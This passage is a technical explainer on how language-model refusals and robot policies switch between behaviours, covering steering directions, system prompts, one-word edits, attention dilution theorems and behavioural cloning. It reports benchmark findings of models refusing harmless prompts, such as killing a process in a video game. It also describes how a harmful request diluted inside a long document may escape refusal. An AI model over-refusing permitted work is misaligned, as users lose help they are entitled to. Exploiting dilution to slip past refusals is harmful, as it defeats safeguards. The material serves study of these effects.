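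Reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certain choice by the model, so a steep switch is not evidence that the raters agreed. If 60% of raters want a refusal, training on demonstrations pushes a model towards refusing 60% of the time. With reinforcement learning, the reward gap between refusing and complying is 0.2, which at β = 0.02 gives log-odds of 10, or a refusal rate of 99.995%.

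Labelling errors also widen the band. If a random fifth of the labels are wrong, the average reward gap shrinks by 40% and the band becomes 1.7 times as wide. Training a flexible model on demonstrations with the same errors would push it towards refusing 20% of even the safest requests and only 80% of the most dangerous ones.

### Why longer training keeps raising the steepness

When the labels are perfectly consistent, training on demonstrations would not naturally stop at any finite steepness k. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for a linear classifier, whose log-odds are the product w·x of a weight vector w and the input vector x. They assume the examples are separable, meaning that some w classifies all of them correctly. The loss for an example is ln(1 + exp(−u)), where u is the log-odds in favour of its correct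 label. This loss shrinks as u grows but never reaches zero, so doubling a w that already classifies every example correctly always lowers the loss.

Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss, therefore never comes to rest. Along the direction of any separating vector, the slope of the loss is a sum of strictly negative terms, so it cannot be zero at any finite w. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps

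w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example log-odds of at least 1 in favour of its label. Its direction maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

In the lock family, suppose the demonstrations show compliance at x = 0.4 and refusal at x = 0.6, with nothing in between. If we measure hazard from 0.5, the nearest examples are 0.1 away, so ŵ = 10 and k grows roughly as 10 ln t. Ignoring the remainder, k is 69 after a thousand steps and 138 after a million, and W falls from 0.13 to 0.067. If the nearest examples are at 0.49 and 0.51 instead, k grows ten times as fast. So training on pairs of nearly identical requests with opposite labels is a good way to make a switch steep.

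*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* finds that the direction of w settles very slowly, with an error that typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly making the weights larger while slowly turning them towards the largest margin. This can still improve the classifier after it stops making errors on its training examples, even if the loss on new examples rises. That loss can rise because larger weights also increase the log-odds of the wrong answer on examples that the classifier gets wrong. In a refusal switch, a harmless request on the wrong side of c would become more likely to be refused as the weights grew.

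The theorem does not cover a whole language model. It assumes plain gradient descent with no penalty on large weights, and such a penalty would stop the weights from growing indefinitely. Soudry and colleagues extend the result to several classes and to a single layer of a deep network under restrictive conditions. They also note that popular optimisers such as Adam converge to a different direction.

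Inconsistent labels also stop the growth, because no w can fit every example. If one label in twenty is wrong at both x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, the best log-odds at x = 0.6 are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. That fixes k at 29 and W at 0.31, however long training lasts.

### Many directions, one dial

Researchers have linked refusal to a direction in activation space, the space of the vectors passed between a network's layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different kinds of refusal share one direction, using 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six sets concern safety and content rules, such as hate speech, help with crimes or unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests that are beyond the model's abilities or that treat it as a person, two contain incomplete or unanswerable questions, and one contains harmless requests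 that sound dangerous.

For each set, they averaged the activations over 32 prompts that call for a refusal and over 32 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the directions were clearly distinct. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

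The team then steered Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B towards refusal by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations while the model wrote its reply. They used 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. Without steering, the model had refused half the prompts in each group. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on harmless ones. In Llama and Qwen, ten of the directions raised it to 88% to 100% on harmful prompts and 85% to 100% on harmless ones. The eleventh, the direction for incomplete questions, raised it to only 65% on harmful prompts and 70% on harmless ones in Llama, and left it at about 50% in Qwen.

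The directions differed more in the style of the refusals. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it remind users that it is not human, and steering with the direction for incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Other directions led to moral judgements, professional disclaimers or warnings about illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single dial for whether the model refuses, while each one shapes how it refuses.

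This result follows partly from how the team measured it. A choice between refusing and complying has only one log-odds, so any vector that affects the choice must raise or lower that number. The team also chose steering strengths that produced refusal rates of at least 90% on harmful prompts, and differences between directions are hard to see when the rates are that close to 100%. At lower strengths, the directions for requests unrelated to safety took effect slightly more gradually.

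As a second line of evidence, they examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others appeared only in particular styles or subjects. Steering with the ten features most associated with refusal in each set also raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, while random features had a much weaker effect. The evidence for a shared core therefore doesn't depend only on rates near 100%.

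The dial acts mainly on c, because it raises refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. Accuracy in the main steering test stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% for all models and directions, so steering made the models refuse more often without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

System prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation, seem to work in a similar way, judging by *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). The paper separates the two effects with signal detection theory. If a model refuses a share H of unsafe requests and a share F of safe ones, its discriminability and bias are

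d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and bias = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe and 10% of safe requests has a d′ of 2.56 and no bias. If a stricter system prompt raises these rates to 98% and 30%, d′ is still about 2.6, but the bias becomes −0.76. Discriminability is not the same as k, though. A model with a very steep switch on every topic can still have a low d′ if c varies a lot between topics.

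### Evidence for a nonlinear structure

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear and has many parts. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless instructions in six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families, then compressed the data to a few dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

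The separation between harmful and harmless instructions was scored on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. At the best layer of each model, the scores were −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. In one Qwen model, the harmful instructions also formed smaller clusters. The separation appeared early in Qwen and grew towards the later layers in Llama.

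These maps show how prompts separate but do not show what makes a model refuse. The harmful and harmless instructions come from different datasets, so they may differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness. UMAP and t-SNE are designed to bring out clusters, so clearer separation in their plots does not prove that the network uses a nonlinear rule.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such maps. Its experiments swapped components of OLMo-3's internal representation of harm between prompts. Swapping the component with the most variance changed almost nothing, even though that component matched harm best. As the experiments swapped more components, the effect on refusals levelled off at about a quarter of the possible change, while the effect on the model's own judgements of harm reached about two thirds. Because the effect on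 refusals rises and then stays flat, it is not linear, which supports Hildebrandt and colleagues' broader claim better than their own maps do.

The two pictures are compatible. A network could use many nonlinear features to detect different kinds of harm, then add their contributions into a single refusal score. Steering would reveal the score, and maps of the prompts would reveal the variety of features that feed into it.

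### Adding up evidence

If contributions to the log-odds add up, we should be able to predict when behaviour will switch. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, using personality traits. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. The five main datasets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of moral nihilism, with 1,000 questions each. "Yes" fits the trait in half of the questions and "No" in the other half, so a model cannot match the trait by always answering "Yes".

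The team changed the model's answers in two ways. They put up to 128 example questions before the real one, all with answers that fit the trait, and they steered the activations along a direction for the trait. Their model of the result starts from Bayes' rule, by which the odds after seeing evidence are the odds before it times a likelihood ratio. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

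log-odds of the trait = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting log-odds, which is strongly negative for traits that the model normally rejects. If each example added the same amount of evidence, the last term would be γN, but earlier work had found diminishing returns that follow a power law, which the exponent α describes. The team assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the activations, so steering adds the same amount, a·m, for every prompt.

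Behaviour switches where the sum is zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2, the log-odds without steering are √N − 6. The probability of an answer that fits the trait is 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36, 88% after 64 and 98% after 100. Steering with m = 1 moves the 50% point from 36 examples to 16, and m = −1 moves it to 64.

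With the same numbers, a linear change inside the model can cause a sudden change outside. Raising m from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the log-odds regardless of the number of examples. After 16 examples, that raises the probability from 12% to 88%. With no examples it raises it only from 0.2% to 12%, and after 100 examples from 98% to 99.97%. This is because the logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. A person who adds examples one by one will therefore see almost nothing happen for a while, then a rapid change.

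The formula predicted answers well at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had not used to estimate its four parameters. Across the five traits, the average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover points N* was 0.97. The crossover correlations were 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B needed far fewer examples to switch, and the formula still predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The formula also worked on a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news (0.96). It worked somewhat less well for traits that the models already tended to show (0.87).

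Most held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used for the fit, so these correlations mainly test interpolation. The formula holds only within a limited range of m. Very strong steering pushed the answers back towards 50%, even after many examples, so the log-odds are linear only in part of the activation space. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini.

The experiment tested personality questions, and refusal may not follow the same formula. Joad and colleagues' dial raised refusals on very different prompts, which is consistent with the a·m term. But we can't tell from refusal rates close to 100% whether the log-odds rose linearly.

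The fitted curves are also averages over many questions and sets of examples, and averaging makes a switch look more gradual than it is. Suppose every family of requests has a steep switch with k = 1,000, but the midpoints vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The refusal rate for each family then climbs from 1% to 99% over a width of less than 0.01, while the average refusal rate takes a width of about 0.47 to make the same climb.

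### Measured response curves

Measuring k for refusals directly would require the log-odds of refusal on many closely spaced versions of the same request. Estimating these by sampling is slow, because it takes hundreds of replies to distinguish a refusal rate of 1% from 0.1%. Researchers can instead read the probabilities of typical refusal phrases from the network's output. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of phrases, including "I cannot" and "I'm not able". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses only the opening "I can't", which covers about 88% of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals in a set of 11,000 prompts. However, a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen answered one only about 76% of the time. The measure is smooth and takes little compute, but the curve for one phrase may be steep even if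 the curve for refusals in general is not.

Some models barely switch at all over the range a test covers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a model that refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of requests with harmful intent at four increasing levels of severity. The rate does not rise steadily with severity, so this is neither a steep switch nor a gradual one.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, looked for thresholds in moral reasoning. They varied the distance between a model's own view and an opposing view presented to it, so their curves do not describe how refusal depends on hazard. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and recorded the probability of each answer. They then repeated each dilemma with a reminder of the model's first answer and an argument for a position d steps away, on the other side of the scale.

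In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probability of the advocated position rose by 39 percentage points at d = 2, by 11 at d = 3, by 0.2 at d = 4, and not at all at d = 5 or 6. To test for a threshold, the researchers compared the fit of two straight lines meeting at a breakpoint with that of a single line. They found clear breakpoints in five of the eight models, at 2.3 steps for Phi-4, 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.5 for GPT-5.4. Two lines fit no better than one for Qwen-2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the fit for Qwen-3.7-Max did not converge.

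A breakpoint here is a bend in the curve, not a jump. A smoother fit suggests that the willingness of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to adopt the advocated position starts to fall steeply around a distance of d = 3 and is close to its floor by about d = 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead adopted the position more readily as the distance grew up to the breakpoint, then less readily beyond it.

Distant arguments also had some effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average answer moved 12% of the way towards positions at least four steps away, compared with 46% for positions one or two steps away. At d = 4, the probability of its original answer fell by 35 points, but almost none of that went to the advocated position, so the outcome was closer to a blend than to a clean choice between the two positions.

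The evidence for the exact breakpoints is fairly weak. There were only six possible distances and few trials at the short ones, such as 13 for GPT-5.4 at d = 2. A curved fit based on distance, each model's initial confidence and how extreme its first answer was explained only 8% to 17% of the variation. In a smaller test with 17 factual questions, three of the four models showed no significant effect of distance.

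In another experiment by Wang and Koch, Phi-4 changed gradually and GPT-4o changed suddenly. Each model gave its view on a dilemma, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and answered again. Phi-4's confidence in its first answer changed by +0.25 when no copies opposed it, +0.18 when one did, −0.09 when two did and −0.36 when all three did. GPT-4o's confidence rose by 0.13 when all three agreed with it and by 0.27 when two opposed it, and fell only when all three opposed it, by 0.15. The experiment cannot show how steep GPT-4o's switch is, because there is no number of opponents between two and three to test.

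## Can one changed word flip the answer?

A continuous function can switch abruptly between behaviours if its inputs have gaps between them, as prompts do. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" are separate strings, so a model could almost always answer the first and refuse the second, without any prompt making both responses likely.

In principle, a continuous function can assign any answers we like to a finite set of prompts. Treat each prompt as one long vector made of its tokens' embeddings, padded to a common length. Let R be the set of prompts the model should refuse and r the smallest distance between any two prompts. The function

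p(v) = max(0, 1 − dist(v, R)/r)

equals 1 on every prompt in R and 0 on all the others, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. It takes the value 0.5 only at vectors that correspond to no text.

A network can't store a separate answer for every prompt, though. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 12 tokens, while a trillion 16-bit parameters hold only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Most of those strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. A network therefore has to rely on features that many prompts share, and it processes every prompt through the same continuous layers. Words with similar uses also tend to have similar embeddings, so replacing "padlock" with "lock" changes the input only slightly. How much the output changes depends on how steep the learned function is in that direction.

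### Between two words

Besides feeding a transformer vectors between words, Marro and colleagues gave each token a duration, which is normally 1. Neither change required retraining. They treat a sentence as a function of continuous time that holds each token's embedding for that token's duration, and they replace the sum in the attention formula with an integral. For a sentence of this kind, the integral reduces to

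yₜ = Σₛ (uₛ exp(qₜ·kₛ / √d) / Zₜ) vₛ,

where uₛ is the duration of token s. If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. A token with a duration of 0.5 counts half as much, and the positions of later tokens move up to close the gap.

Llama 3 was asked how many fruits the sentence "apple apple apple apple" mentions. As the duration of the four words was gradually shortened, its most probable answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, with smooth transitions. In 200 counting tasks across six models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, shortening the words produced on average 2.9 times as many different answers as a model that ignored duration would give.

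The main test of vectors between words used 50 pairs of objects, such as apples and bananas, with four yes-or-no questions per pair. One question was about a property of both objects, one about a property of neither, and two about a property of only one. The researchers moved from one object's vector to the other's in 40 steps and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They left out the cases, about 40% of the total, in which the two versions of a question had different numbers of tokens.

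Steepness here is the largest slope along the path divided by the total range of the output, so a straight ramp scores 1. The average was 6.2, ranging from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi-3. A logistic curve with a steepness of 6.2 has a k of about 25 and rises from 10% to 90% over 18% of the path. This is only a rough guide, because the average includes questions with the same answer at both ends, where the total range can be tiny. In 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least five percentage points outside the range set by the two real words. Similar effects appeared between cats and dogs and between water and juice.

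The questions were about ordinary facts, so the results do not measure how steeply a model switches between refusal and compliance. But they suggest how one word can flip an answer without an extreme slope. A user who replaces one word with another crosses the whole path between them in one step, and no real word lies within a transition band that covers 18% of that path.

### One word and a refusal

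A one-word edit can change what a request means, and then the model's answer should flip. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from such edits. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. The safe prompts cover ten types, including figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events.

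At temperature 0, GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts and 6.4% of the safe ones, so small edits correctly flipped its answer on most pairs. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully or partly refused every unsafe prompt, but it also fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. An early Mistral model answered nearly all the safe prompts but also most of the unsafe ones. Small edits therefore often failed to change Llama 2's and Mistral's answers when they should have.

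Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe prompts to lexical overfitting, meaning that models react to words like "kill" and neglect the context. That explanation is plausible, but every prompt in the test contains an alarming word or subject, so the test does not compare the same request with and without one.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. A separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. Across eight models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 families, with ten replies per prompt, the replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing a word that their method had marked as unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points.

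Adding a word had larger effects. The team took 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused 39% of the time on average, and inserted one unrelated word associated with harm. Refusals rose by 32 percentage points when the word was at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. On 130 prompts that all eight models had answered, a word at the end raised refusals by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

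They then scored more than 70,000 words by how far each one pushed Qwen3.5-4B's internal state towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. When they appended the ten highest-scoring words to harmless prompts that the model had refused less than 1% of the time, the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. Words describing a writing style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", lowered refusals. They also tried 24 words that they guessed might reassure a model, including educational and professional ones, but none of the six groups clearly lowered refusals.

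The synonym test is the clearest evidence that wording matters apart from meaning, because an added word may change the request as the model reads it. In 98.6% of the refusals after a high-scoring word was added, the model treated the word as part of what the user wanted. The figures are averages, so a drop of 28 points doesn't necessarily mean that any prompt flipped completely.

The rise in log-odds that lifts a prompt's refusal rate from 39% to 69% would lift a 1% rate to only 3.4%. The ten highest-scoring words must therefore have affected the harmless prompts much more strongly than an average harm word would.

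Some 2026 models still often refuse harmless requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts from biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials on the benign prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% of trials on the whole set. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the whole set. The benchmark also varied the framing around the prompts, a bigger change than one word. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of trials under the standard framing, none under three others and 86.7% under a fourth. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied by only 5.6 points, but it refused nearly everything under every framing, so the rate had little room to change.

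Developers can train a model to respond to what a user requests rather than to the words used. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs requests for a factual explanation with requests to argue for a cause, where both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary, while refusals of harmful ones stayed high. The paper also puts alarming words in safe settings, such as "shoot" in competitive games and "liquidate assets" in venture capital.

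### How length dilutes a word

The prompts in these experiments are mostly short. In a long prompt, attention averages over many more tokens, so a single token may have very little effect. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that in certain transformers, exchanging any one token other than the last changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by the prompt length n.

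The proof starts from the attention scores, the numbers that go into the softmax. If they all lie between −A and A, the weight on any one token is at most

exp(A) / (exp(A) + (n − 1) exp(−A)).

For A = 1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.7%. In the first layer, then, the changed token can move the vectors at other positions only slightly. The vector at its own position changes by a larger amount, because each layer adds its input back to its output. In the next layer, the other positions again give that one vector little weight, and the small changes they carry from the first layer stay small when averaged. After k layers, the change at any other position is at most

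Hᵏ C²ᵏ D / n,

where H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention operations) per layer, D is the distance between the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and C depends on the network's weights. A synonym with a similar embedding has a small D and therefore a lower limit.

The constants in the bound are enormous for real models. With 32 layers of 32 heads, Hᵏ alone is about 10⁴⁸, so the bound rules nothing out at any input length a user could reach. Hahn points out that the result is asymptotic and that one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes for any fixed maximum length.

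The bound also limits only the change in probabilities, and even a small change can flip the answer that greedy decoding chooses. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer by hand that determines whether a string of bits starts with 1. With n = 1,000 and a modest attention score, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5003 if the first bit is 1 and 0.4997 if it is 0. Choosing the more probable answer is always correct, but sampling is correct only slightly more than half the time, and the rounding errors of a 16-bit format would easily exceed the difference.

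### Continuity and isolation

Hahn's proof covers transformers in which every position attends to the whole input. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chat models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The second position averages over just two tokens, so changing the first token can greatly alter the second position's output, and that change could spread to later positions.

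Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved that this effect stays under control. Let T(a) be the next-token probabilities after prompt a. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any two prompts a and b of the same length with the same last token,

if a and b differ in at most a share δ of their positions, then ‖T(a) − T(b)‖ ≤ ε.

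δ depends only on the model and on ε, so the same δ works for prompts of any length. The proof goes layer by layer, showing that after each layer the two prompts still have similar vectors at most positions, including the last. The vectors can differ more near the start of the prompt, but this affects only a small share of positions.

The theorem requires a compact positional encoding, which means that the numbers that represent a token's position stay within a bounded region however long the prompt is. The common sinusoidal and rotary encodings meet this condition. The network's other operations must be continuous. Chat software normally ends every prompt with the same marker before the model's turn, so the condition on the last token usually holds. The condition on length is more restrictive because it allows swapping one token for another but not inserting one, so the theorem does not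 directly cover the insertions of Zhang and colleagues.

Pasten and colleagues tested the theorem by asking models to continue a string of 190 zeros. They made 100 altered copies with 1s at random positions, never changing the last zero, and counted how often the predicted next token changed. Altering one position never changed the prediction in any model, and altering nine changed it in only two models. Changes near the end had the most effect, and those near the start had almost none. But a zero is still a reasonable continuation after one stray 1, so the test does not show that a model fails to respond to a change that matters.

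The second test, which is harder to dismiss, paired each of 100 Python functions with a version containing a one-token syntax error, such as "for" in place of "=". The models had to say whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, while phi-4 gave the same answer every time. Larger Gemma 3 models did better than smaller ones. Continuity may not be the main cause of the failures, since a model that is bad at finding syntax errors would also fail. Llama's result also shows that one token in a prompt of well over 100 tokens can change the answer.

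Continuity leads to a second theorem, which limits the infinite sequences a model can learn. Pasten and colleagues say that a model eventually learns a sequence if, beyond some length, it always gives the correct next token a higher probability than any other, by a fixed margin. Suppose it learns the sequence of all zeros. A sequence with a 1 only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on differs from it at just 20 of the first million positions. By continuity, the model's predictions for the two sequences become almost identical, so it predicts 0 where the second sequence has a 1. In general, a model that learns one sequence can't learn another that differs from it at infinitely many positions if those positions make up a small enough share of the total. To avoid this limit, a model would have to give up the fixed margin between the correct token and the others.

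A similar argument applies to refusal. Suppose a model confidently answers each of a series of ever longer harmless documents, and one sentence in each is replaced with a harmful request of the same length. Once the documents are long enough, the theorem implies that the model will start its replies to both versions in almost the same way.

### How layer normalisation gets around the limit

Layer normalisation can undo the dilution by making small differences large again. It computes

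LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + κ),

where κ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak set κ to 0 and add a final layer that turns the network's output score s into the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). With d entries, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is |s|√(2/d), so the first entry becomes +√(d/2) if s is positive and −√(d/2) if it is negative. With d = 8, the result is +2 or −2, whether s was 1 or a billionth. The output layer can then multiply this by any constant, which brings the probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as one likes.

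This works because the function jumps at s = 0, where it is undefined. It is neither continuous nor Lipschitz, so neither theorem applies. Real implementations use a positive κ. If κ is 0.00001, a common choice, normalisation can magnify a small difference at most 316 times. In Chiang and Cholak's experiments, the network was more confident with a positive κ than without normalisation, but its confidence still fell as strings got longer.

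Their other remedy multiplies the attention scores by ln n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, which makes attention sharper as the prompt grows. If one token's score was 2 above all the others, it is now 2 ln n above them, and the token's attention weight is n²/(n² + n − 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. The theorem of Pasten and colleagues does not apply here because the scaling factor has no upper limit. When they added such scaling to existing models, the predictions for the altered strings of zeros changed much more often.

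### The same word in a short prompt and a long one

The experiments and the theorems are consistent once we account for prompt length. One word is 8% of a 12-word prompt and 0.008% of a 12,000-word one. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 7.6% of the time, and replacing one word raises the log-odds of refusal in proportion to the attention weight on that word. We set the size of the effect so that the replacement raises the refusal rate to 92% in the 12-word prompt. The table compares a model that attends equally to every word with one whose attention score for the replaced word is 10 higher than for the rest (A = 5 in Hahn's formula). The numbers are invented, and we count each word as one token.

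| Words in the prompt | Weight, equal attention | Refusal rate | Weight, focused attention | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3% | 92% | 99.9% | 92% |
| 12,000 | 0.008% | 7.6% | 65% | 68% |
| 1,200,000 | 0.00008% | 7.6% | 1.8% | 8.2% |

Both models are consistent with the theorems, since the word's effect eventually disappears as the prompt grows. With equal attention, it is gone long before 12,000 words. With focused attention, the word still flips the answer in most samples at that length, and its effect disappears only when the prompt is as long as a shelf of novels. The theorems guarantee that the effect disappears at some length for each model they cover, but they don't specify that length, and it may exceed the longest prompt the model accepts.

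So a model need not overlook a harmful request late in a long conversation. The request usually has more than one word, and it comes near the end, where changes had the most effect in the test with zeros. Training can also make attention focus on it. Reasoning may help too, because the continuity theorem no longer applies if the number of reasoning steps grows with the length of the prompt. But OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini made errors in at least 20% of cases on the syntax task.

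The more realistic risk is that a model detects harm by adding up weak hints from many words. Its attention is spread out, so a harmful sentence that the model would refuse if it appeared alone could have little effect in the middle of a long document. The same dilution would make the model less likely to refuse to summarise a novel just because it contains the word "bomb" once.

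## Why do policies with continuous actions average two behaviours?

A robot's action is often a number, such as a steering angle, and numbers can be averaged. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1), and every action in between hits it. Starting from the same state, half of the human demonstrations go left and half go right. The robot's network learns by behavioural cloning, which means copying demonstrations, and training minimises the squared error. If the network outputs m, its average loss is

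½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1.

The loss is lowest at m = 0, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle. Passing safely on either side would give a loss of 2, twice the loss for crashing. If 70% of the demonstrations go right, the loss is lowest at m = 0.4, and the robot still crashes. More demonstrations or a larger network would not help, because the output that minimizes the loss causes the crash.

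Other losses behave differently. The average absolute error, ½|m + 1| + ½|m − 1|, equals 1 everywhere from −1 to +1, so the crash and a safe pass have the same loss. If 60% of the demonstrations go right, the minimum is at +1, the safe pass on the right.

In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) pointed out that averaging is harmless in classification. If we label refusals 1 and compliant replies 0, the average label is the probability of refusing, which is what we want to know. But for continuous quantities, the average of several correct values may not be correct.

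### Conflicts and jumps

A policy can also average two behaviours when no two demonstrations conflict. Let the obstacle's position s vary along a line one metre long, with s = 0 at the centre of the robot's path. The demonstrators always pass on the side with more room, so they go right when the obstacle is left of centre (s < 0) and left when it is right of centre (s > 0). Every state except s = 0 now has a single correct action, but that action jumps from +1 to −1 as s crosses 0.

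By the bound derived earlier, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 50 needs a distance of at least 2/50 = 0.04 to change its output by 2, so the robot crashes whenever the obstacle is in a band at least four centimetres wide. If all positions are equally likely, it crashes in at least 4% of runs. With a Lipschitz constant of 500, the minimum falls to 0.4%.

A steeper network therefore helps with a jump but not with a conflict. The two are easy to confuse because the robot heads for the middle in both cases.

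In *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning*, Piché, Pardiñas and colleagues (2022) tested a task where the correct action jumps even though the demonstrations don't conflict. The agent sees its own position and two goals, and must go to whichever goal is further left. When the goals have almost the same horizontal position, moving one of them slightly can change which goal is correct. The team trained policies on 100,000 demonstrations, then tested them with goals whose horizontal positions differed by at most 0.0001. A network that output the action directly ended up at a point between the goals and rarely reached either. If the goals are 0.1 apart vertically, a policy would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 500 to switch between them as the horizontal difference goes from −0.0001 to 0.0001.

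A policy based on an energy function (explained below) reached the correct goal half the time, no better than guessing, so it had not learned to tell which goal was further left. But it went to one of the goals instead of stopping between them.

### Mixtures and discretised actions

A mixture density network outputs a probability distribution made up of several bell curves instead of a single action:

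p(a | o) = Σᵢ wᵢ(o) N(a; μᵢ(o), σᵢ(o)²)

Here o is the observation, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and each curve N has a centre μᵢ and a width σᵢ. Training maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions. If the demonstrations are split evenly between −1 and +1, the network can learn a narrow curve at each value, each with a weight of ½. The software picks one curve at random and draws an action from it.

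This also helps with a jump, because the weights can shift smoothly from one curve to the other as the obstacle moves across the path, while the centres stay where they are. Near s = 0 the robot sometimes picks the side with less room, but it still avoids the obstacle. The designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, and the robot will crash again if the software uses the mean of the distribution as the action.

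Another method divides the range of actions into bins and trains the network to give each bin a probability, much as a language model does for tokens. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of joints, and six joints with 20 bins each have 64 million. The Behavior Transformer (BET) therefore sorts the demonstrated actions into clusters, chooses a cluster, and then adds a continuous correction.

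A policy that chooses between behaviours at random can still blend them over time. If a robot picks a side at random at each of five steps, it picks the same side throughout only one time in 16. Otherwise it zigzags towards the obstacle. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw BET fail to commit to a side in Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position and can go around the block either way. A policy that chooses a whole sequence of actions at once is less likely to switch sides like this.

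### Minimising an energy

In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) used a network that takes an observation and a candidate action and returns a score called the energy. At run time, the software searches for the action with the lowest energy. Florence and colleagues call this an implicit policy, and one that outputs the action directly an explicit policy.

The lowest point of a continuous function can jump. For the moving obstacle, take the energy

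E(s, a) = (a² − 1)² + s·a.

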